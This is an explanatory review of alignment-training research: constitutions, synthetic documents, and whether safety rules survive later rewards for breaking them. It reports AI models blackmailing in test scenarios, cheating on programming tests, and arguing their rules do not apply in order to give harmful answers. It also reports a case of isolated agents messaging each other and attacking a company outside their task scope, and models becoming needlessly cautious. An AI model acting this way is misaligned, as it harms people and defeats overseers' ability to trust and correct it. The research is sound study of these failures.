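Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Some described an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation. A story can include a character's thoughts, so it can show reasons as well as actions. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether showing the reasons matters, because any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

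Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same information. When Kutasov and colleagues converted each document into a question and answer, the resulting models recalled fewer facts and made up more. This may be because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents in pre-training, whereas training on conversations that present unfamiliar claims may teach them to invent answers.

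Models did not fully apply what they learned about Claude to themselves. After this training, they answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The name works like an unintended condition on the rule, so an assistant that a company has renamed "Officebot" might follow the constitution less reliably. Developers could check this by repeating their tests under several names.

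### Separating reasons from quality and variety

The drop from 15% to 3% may not come from the reasons alone, because the added instructions also told the assistant to be transparent, follow established norms and leave final decisions to humans. Those instructions could change what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 conversations in each dataset.

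An experiment on the advice dataset shows how much the quality of answers can matter. To create each conversation, Claude drafted and revised a question, then wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then compared the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit better. Misalignment was 2% without the question revision, which is within the margin of error of the full method, but 19% without the final answer rewrite, barely better than with no training at all.

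The unrewritten answers already gave advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably included some reasons, so giving reasons is not enough by itself. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, corrected bad advice or removed stock phrases, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

More varied training also helps, at least in RL. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to safety training in which users made harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Performance on the honeypots improved faster, by a small but significant amount. The change added no explanations, so some of the improvement in agents comes from variety alone.

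Li and colleagues' comparison of subrules with reasons is still the best evidence for the effect of reasons specifically, because it held length and the amount of data constant. But the clearest difference was in how models justified harm in their reasoning, and judging that requires interpretation.

### Results from other groups

Anthropic employees or members of its fellowship programme carried out both studies, and several worked on both. The studies also used the same family of scenarios, in which an agent can gain from harming people. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may get different results with different models and methods.

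The closest thing to a replication is *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal Google DeepMind report from June 2026. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing positive traits, on conversations demonstrating them, or on both. They then gave it four tests unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client had delusions, and in another, an automated auditor pressed it for five turns to violate a trait. Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them.

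For weeks, the documents brought no benefit and often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but did not reliably act on them. The list of traits that worked best also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them. This fits the idea that reasons help, but the researchers changed several things at once and didn't test the explanations separately.

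They also saw a rule spread too far. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they generated many examples of it doing this. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" They say that too many examples of "if X then Y" teach a model to always do Y. The honeypot tests count harmful actions, so they would not detect that a model had become far too cautious. For example, if the office assistant learned the reasons for privacy and then refused to give an employee's blood type to a paramedic, its misalignment rate would not change.

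OpenAI reported a mostly negative result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, before either Anthropic study. It trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a good action, another on documents about AIs that chose a bad one, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training in subjects such as maths and programming.

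The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. But on most chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones did about equally well, and on the agent tests all three copies were indistinguishable on average. This isn't a direct test of Li and colleagues' method, because the documents described fictional choices rather than a specification, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed them.

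One of the exceptions was blackmail, where the model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. The Anthropic studies relied heavily on scenarios like this. If documents affect blackmail more than other behaviour, those studies may overestimate how widely the method works.

Khursheed and colleagues found that a full programme of documents, demonstrations and RL did little to reduce agentic misalignment. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said only that the constitution required the rules, and one derived the other rules from support for America. The models trained on the first two took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the model trained on the third did so about as often. The reasons also made little difference when later training rewarded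 the models for breaking the rules.

This slightly favours teaching reasons, but the reasons were strange. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The rules also didn't cover self-preservation, but the specification that Li and colleagues used did. That could explain much of the difference between the results, and it suggests that a specification helps most with the problems it covers.

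The effects of teaching through documents can also wear off without any opposing reward. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a model values about animals this way, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

### Do models connect values as people do?

Someone who writes "protect privacy, because people deserve respect" expects the rule and the reason to support each other. Liu and colleagues tested whether models connect values the way the values' written descriptions suggest. They trained four models on 49 values from Claude's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how each model's choices shifted across a set of 66 values.

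Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when following each value predicted this much better (0.45), although a perfect measure of this kind could have reached about 0.89. Comparing examples of behaviour also worked much better than comparing descriptions.

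They then trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. After a model chose an action, they inserted a reply that went against its values and checked whether the model continued in its original direction. Models resisted better when the internal activity for the six values was similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly predict resistance.

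These models never read an explanation of how the values fit together, so the study doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, in which documents supplied the connection. But it means developers can't assume a model will connect a rule to its reason just because the connection is obvious to a reader. They would have to train the model and test whether it does.

A better test would keep every demonstrated action the same and change only the explanation. One group of models would learn the real reason for a rule, another would learn an irrelevant reason of the same length, and a third would get more examples instead of a reason. The tests would include cases where the reason extends the rule, such as the question about sick leave, and cases where it limits the rule, such as the paramedic. If learning the real reason improved results in both kinds of case, it would be hard to attribute the improvement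 to extra caution, better writing or more varied data.

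## Do learned safety rules survive later rewards for breaking them?

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can reward it for breaking a rule that an earlier stage taught, often by accident. Suppose the office assistant has learned to decline when unauthorised people ask for personal records, and its developers then train it on users' ratings. People who get the file they wanted give five stars, and people who don't get it give one, so the training unintentionally rewards the assistant for disclosing records.

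No part of the network protects rules from later training, so the assistant might stop declining altogether. It might instead keep declining in general but learn an unintended exception for the kind of case that the later training rewarded. If it reasons in writing before it answers, it might still mention the rule but conclude that the rule doesn't cover the request.

### Five rules, then a reward for breaking one

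Khursheed and colleagues tested how well careful training protects rules against rewards for breaking them. Their constitutions had five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The last two make it easy to measure how much of a constitution a model has absorbed, because the original model, gpt-oss-20b, had neither preference.

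They taught each constitution in three stages, which they call character training. The models first trained on synthetic documents about the rules, as in Li and colleagues' model spec midtraining, and then on example answers that followed the constitution. Finally, they trained for 60 steps of RL, with another language model scoring how well they followed the constitution. By the end, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, so they had learned at least those rules.

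The models received the first opposing reward for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests came in a particular format. Each request appeared twice in training, once in that format and once as originally written. The models still received a penalty for answering a harmful request in its original form. The training therefore taught the rule "refuse harmful requests unless they come in this format".

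This exception lacked the features that usually make exceptions hard to learn. The format was easy to detect, half of the training prompts used it, and pairs of prompts that differed only in format showed exactly where the exception applied. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to 313 new requests in that format.

| Model | Before opposing reward | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
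|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, with continued reward for following the constitution | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 65% |

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. In the last row, a judge scored some of the other prompts for following the constitution instead of for helpfulness. This held the rate to 65%, but that was still much higher than at 60 steps, so longer training might have raised it further. Harmful answers to the same requests in their original form stayed rare throughout, so the models still followed the rule but applied it in fewer cases.

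Most of the increase came from the opposing reward itself. When Khursheed and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in the new format with harmless ones, the character-trained models' rate rose only to about 8%, the original model's starting rate.

### Why character training slowed the change

The slowdown doesn't seem to come from the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and after 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests. The models that had the rule ranged from 55% to 64%.

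A more likely cause is that all the character-trained models, including the one without the harm rule, rarely gave harmful answers at the start, so RL had little to reinforce. A model that gives harmful answers 8% of the time has about a 49% chance of giving at least one in a group of eight attempts, while a model that gives them 1% of the time has about an 8% chance. These chances are only a rough guide because the judge also gave partial credit for partly helpful answers.

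The original model learned to give harmful answers even when it rarely gave them at the start. In a separate run, Khursheed and colleagues used a different trigger that had never drawn a harmful answer from the model before training. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the trigger and to fewer than 1% without it.

### Arguing that a rule does not apply

The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and another language model classified it. After 120 steps, the character-trained models justified 92% of their harmful answers by reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was too small to matter or a crime was not violent. The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers, and it often gave no justification at all.

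This probably follows from how RL assigns credit. Character training had taught the models to check their rules before answering. Once training rewarded breaking those rules, checks that ended in an excuse received more reward than checks that ended in refusal, so RL reinforced the excuses along with the answers.

The character-trained models' reasoning also discussed whether to answer, or described the request as harmful, before about 86% of their harmful answers, compared with 24% for the original model. That explains only part of the difference in how often the reasoning narrowed the rule. When the reasoning raised the issue, it narrowed the rule about 72% of the time in the character-trained models and about 25% of the time in the original model.

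The models' written reasoning seems to affect their answers at least sometimes. Khursheed and colleagues started the reasoning with either a sentence about checking the constitution or a neutral one about restating the problem. The outcomes differed in 677 of 3,458 cases, and in 524 of those the model refused only with the constitution opening. Putting the whole constitution in the prompt also reduced harmful answers, but most of the effect of the opposing reward remained with either reminder.

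Models made excuses to get around the harm rule about equally often under all three constitutions, whether or not the constitution gave reasons for its rules. Li and colleagues had found that giving reasons made such excuses rarer, but their tests did not reward models for making them. The experiment included only one character-training run per constitution, so it could have missed a modest difference.

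Agents also knowingly crossed limits in a real incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that opposing rewards could be one cause of such incidents, but METR investigated the agents' behaviour during the incident, not their training.

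### Rewards for cheating, and what survived

The second opposing reward was closer to a mistake developers might make. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks whose tests a model could pass without doing the work. They then used tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, despite their rule against gaming evaluations.

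Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution did not help here. About a quarter of the training text in each step came from questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. But these were single questions in a chat, while the cheating happened in long programming sessions with tools. A model could earn full reward on both kinds of task by following the rule in conversation and breaking it in code.

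More of the character training survived in situations that the opposing rewards did not cover. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. After the harmful-request training, they lied barely more often than before, while the original model lied more. The cheese preference also mostly survived, much as maze agents kept early preferences that later training did not contradict.

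Still, the learned behaviors did not always survive. The preference for America often faded, even when the later RL contained no opposing reward. Every model also took harmful actions more often in the agentic misalignment tests after the harmful-request training. All these results come from one model with 20 billion weights and from deliberately extreme conditions, in which every programming task allowed cheating. A production system with only a few faulty tasks might well change more slowly.

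### Studies that found persistence

Taught behaviour has lasted better when later training did not reward its opposite. Khursheed and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) that trained a model against scheming, or covertly working against the developers' intentions. The effect of this training weakened only slightly during further RL on capabilities, which did not particularly reward scheming.

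Later training can also oppose a behaviour in only one area. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations, which made up 5% of the training data. They then used bad medical advice to fine-tune both the resulting model and one that had not yet been through RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

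| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at the health tests, which measured behaviour that the new examples directly trained against. The trained traits helped most outside medicine, where they limited the spread of bad behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues found a similar result.

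The comparison can't establish that the traits were responsible, because the other model had received no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of RL might have had the same effect. In a different test, they made a fairer comparison with a model that had received the same amount of RL but no reward for the traits. A prompt that told the models to give poor medical guidance lowered that model's average score by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. This test doesn't show whether the trait-trained model would also better resist further training.

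### How little conflicting data it takes

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that very few contrary examples can reverse a taught preference. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could follow a rule to hire the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that considers things like a crew's qualifications and how recently it worked, but never its price.

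They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens that included documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice. In new cases where the two rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones where the cheapest crew was correct and the charter's choice was not.

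The 2% matters so much because both rules fit the other 98% of examples, so after the replacement only "hire the cheapest crew" fits them all. The model could have kept the charter and memorised 164 exceptions, but "hire the cheapest crew" is a far simpler rule. Simplicity may also explain why the reverse experiment had a weaker effect. A model that had trained on documents about hiring the cheapest crew did so 92% of the time, and 2% of examples favouring the charter lowered this to 46%.

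Without the contrary examples, the model kept following the charter even when the charter's crew cost much more than the cheapest one, but with them, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. In conversation, the two versions of the model knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally. A developer who only asked the second version about its rules would not have noticed that it had mostly stopped following them.

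### Losing a rule without any opposing reward

A rule can also fade when nothing in later training contradicts it, as happened with the values about animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught. Baines and colleagues repeated their test with another model, Gemma 4, on assignments where both rules agreed. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points compared with a control model. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models leaned towards the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used phrases from the charter but still hired the cheapest crew.

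They saw something similar with an invented version of Python. The models learned eight unusual rules from documents, and fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. The models got better at those four but followed the other four less often as fine-tuning went on. Most of these experiments used a single training run for each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In OpenAI's study of documents about AIs that made good or bad choices, the documents' effects also tended to disappear after later reasoning training. That training didn't deliberately reward misbehaviour, but it didn't include safety training either. In the more realistic tests, the documents may have had little effect to begin with. The models in Schoen and colleagues' experiment had been trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, which may be why the effects of their training lasted better.

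*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues (2025) on "alignment elasticity", in which language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pre-training. Safety training usually comes late and uses far less data than pre-training, so this reversion could weaken a safety rule even if no later reward opposes it.

### Learned rules and fixed prohibitions

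*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when an agent should learn a rule from experience and when developers should build it in. In each round, every copy of an agent either completes a task or observes a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy, and only copies that chose it produce further copies. If every copy always completes the task, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct.

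One type of agent in the model learns from how often each action has earned a reward. In a simple version, if completing the task has earned T rewards and observing the rule has earned C, the probability that the agent breaks the rule to complete the task is

$$\frac{1+T}{2+T+C}$$

Suppose people have rewarded the agent 98 times for following the rule and never for breaking it, and it now breaks the rule 1% of the time. It then moves to an environment that rewards only finishing the task. Ten rewards for breaking the rule there raise the rate to 10%, and 98 raise it to 50%. Violations can therefore become common long before the agent stops usually following the rule. Doubling the early training doubles the number of rewards needed to reach 50%, unless the agent forgets. An agent that remembers only its last 50 rewards reaches 50% after 25 rewards for breaking the rule, however long its earlier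 training lasted.

An agent can instead give the task and the rule fixed weights. Brennan and colleagues show that a valuable enough task then outweighs the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. A hard prohibition makes the action impossible, so neither a valuable task nor a later reward can lead the agent to take it. This is useful when a single violation could end the agent's deployment, but the agent can't correct a prohibition that turns out to be wrong.

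Brennan and colleagues also experimented with small neural networks, but they do not claim that language models learn the same way. An agent that counted all its experience equally would hardly have changed after the 164 examples in Baines and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary training also makes an action less likely but not impossible, so it cannot give a language model a true prohibition.

For the office assistant, the closest equivalent would be a permission check in the filing system, outside the model. Later rewards could not change the check, although the assistant might learn to look for a way around it. The check would also need a way to recognise emergencies, or it would stop the assistant from giving a paramedic an employee's blood type.
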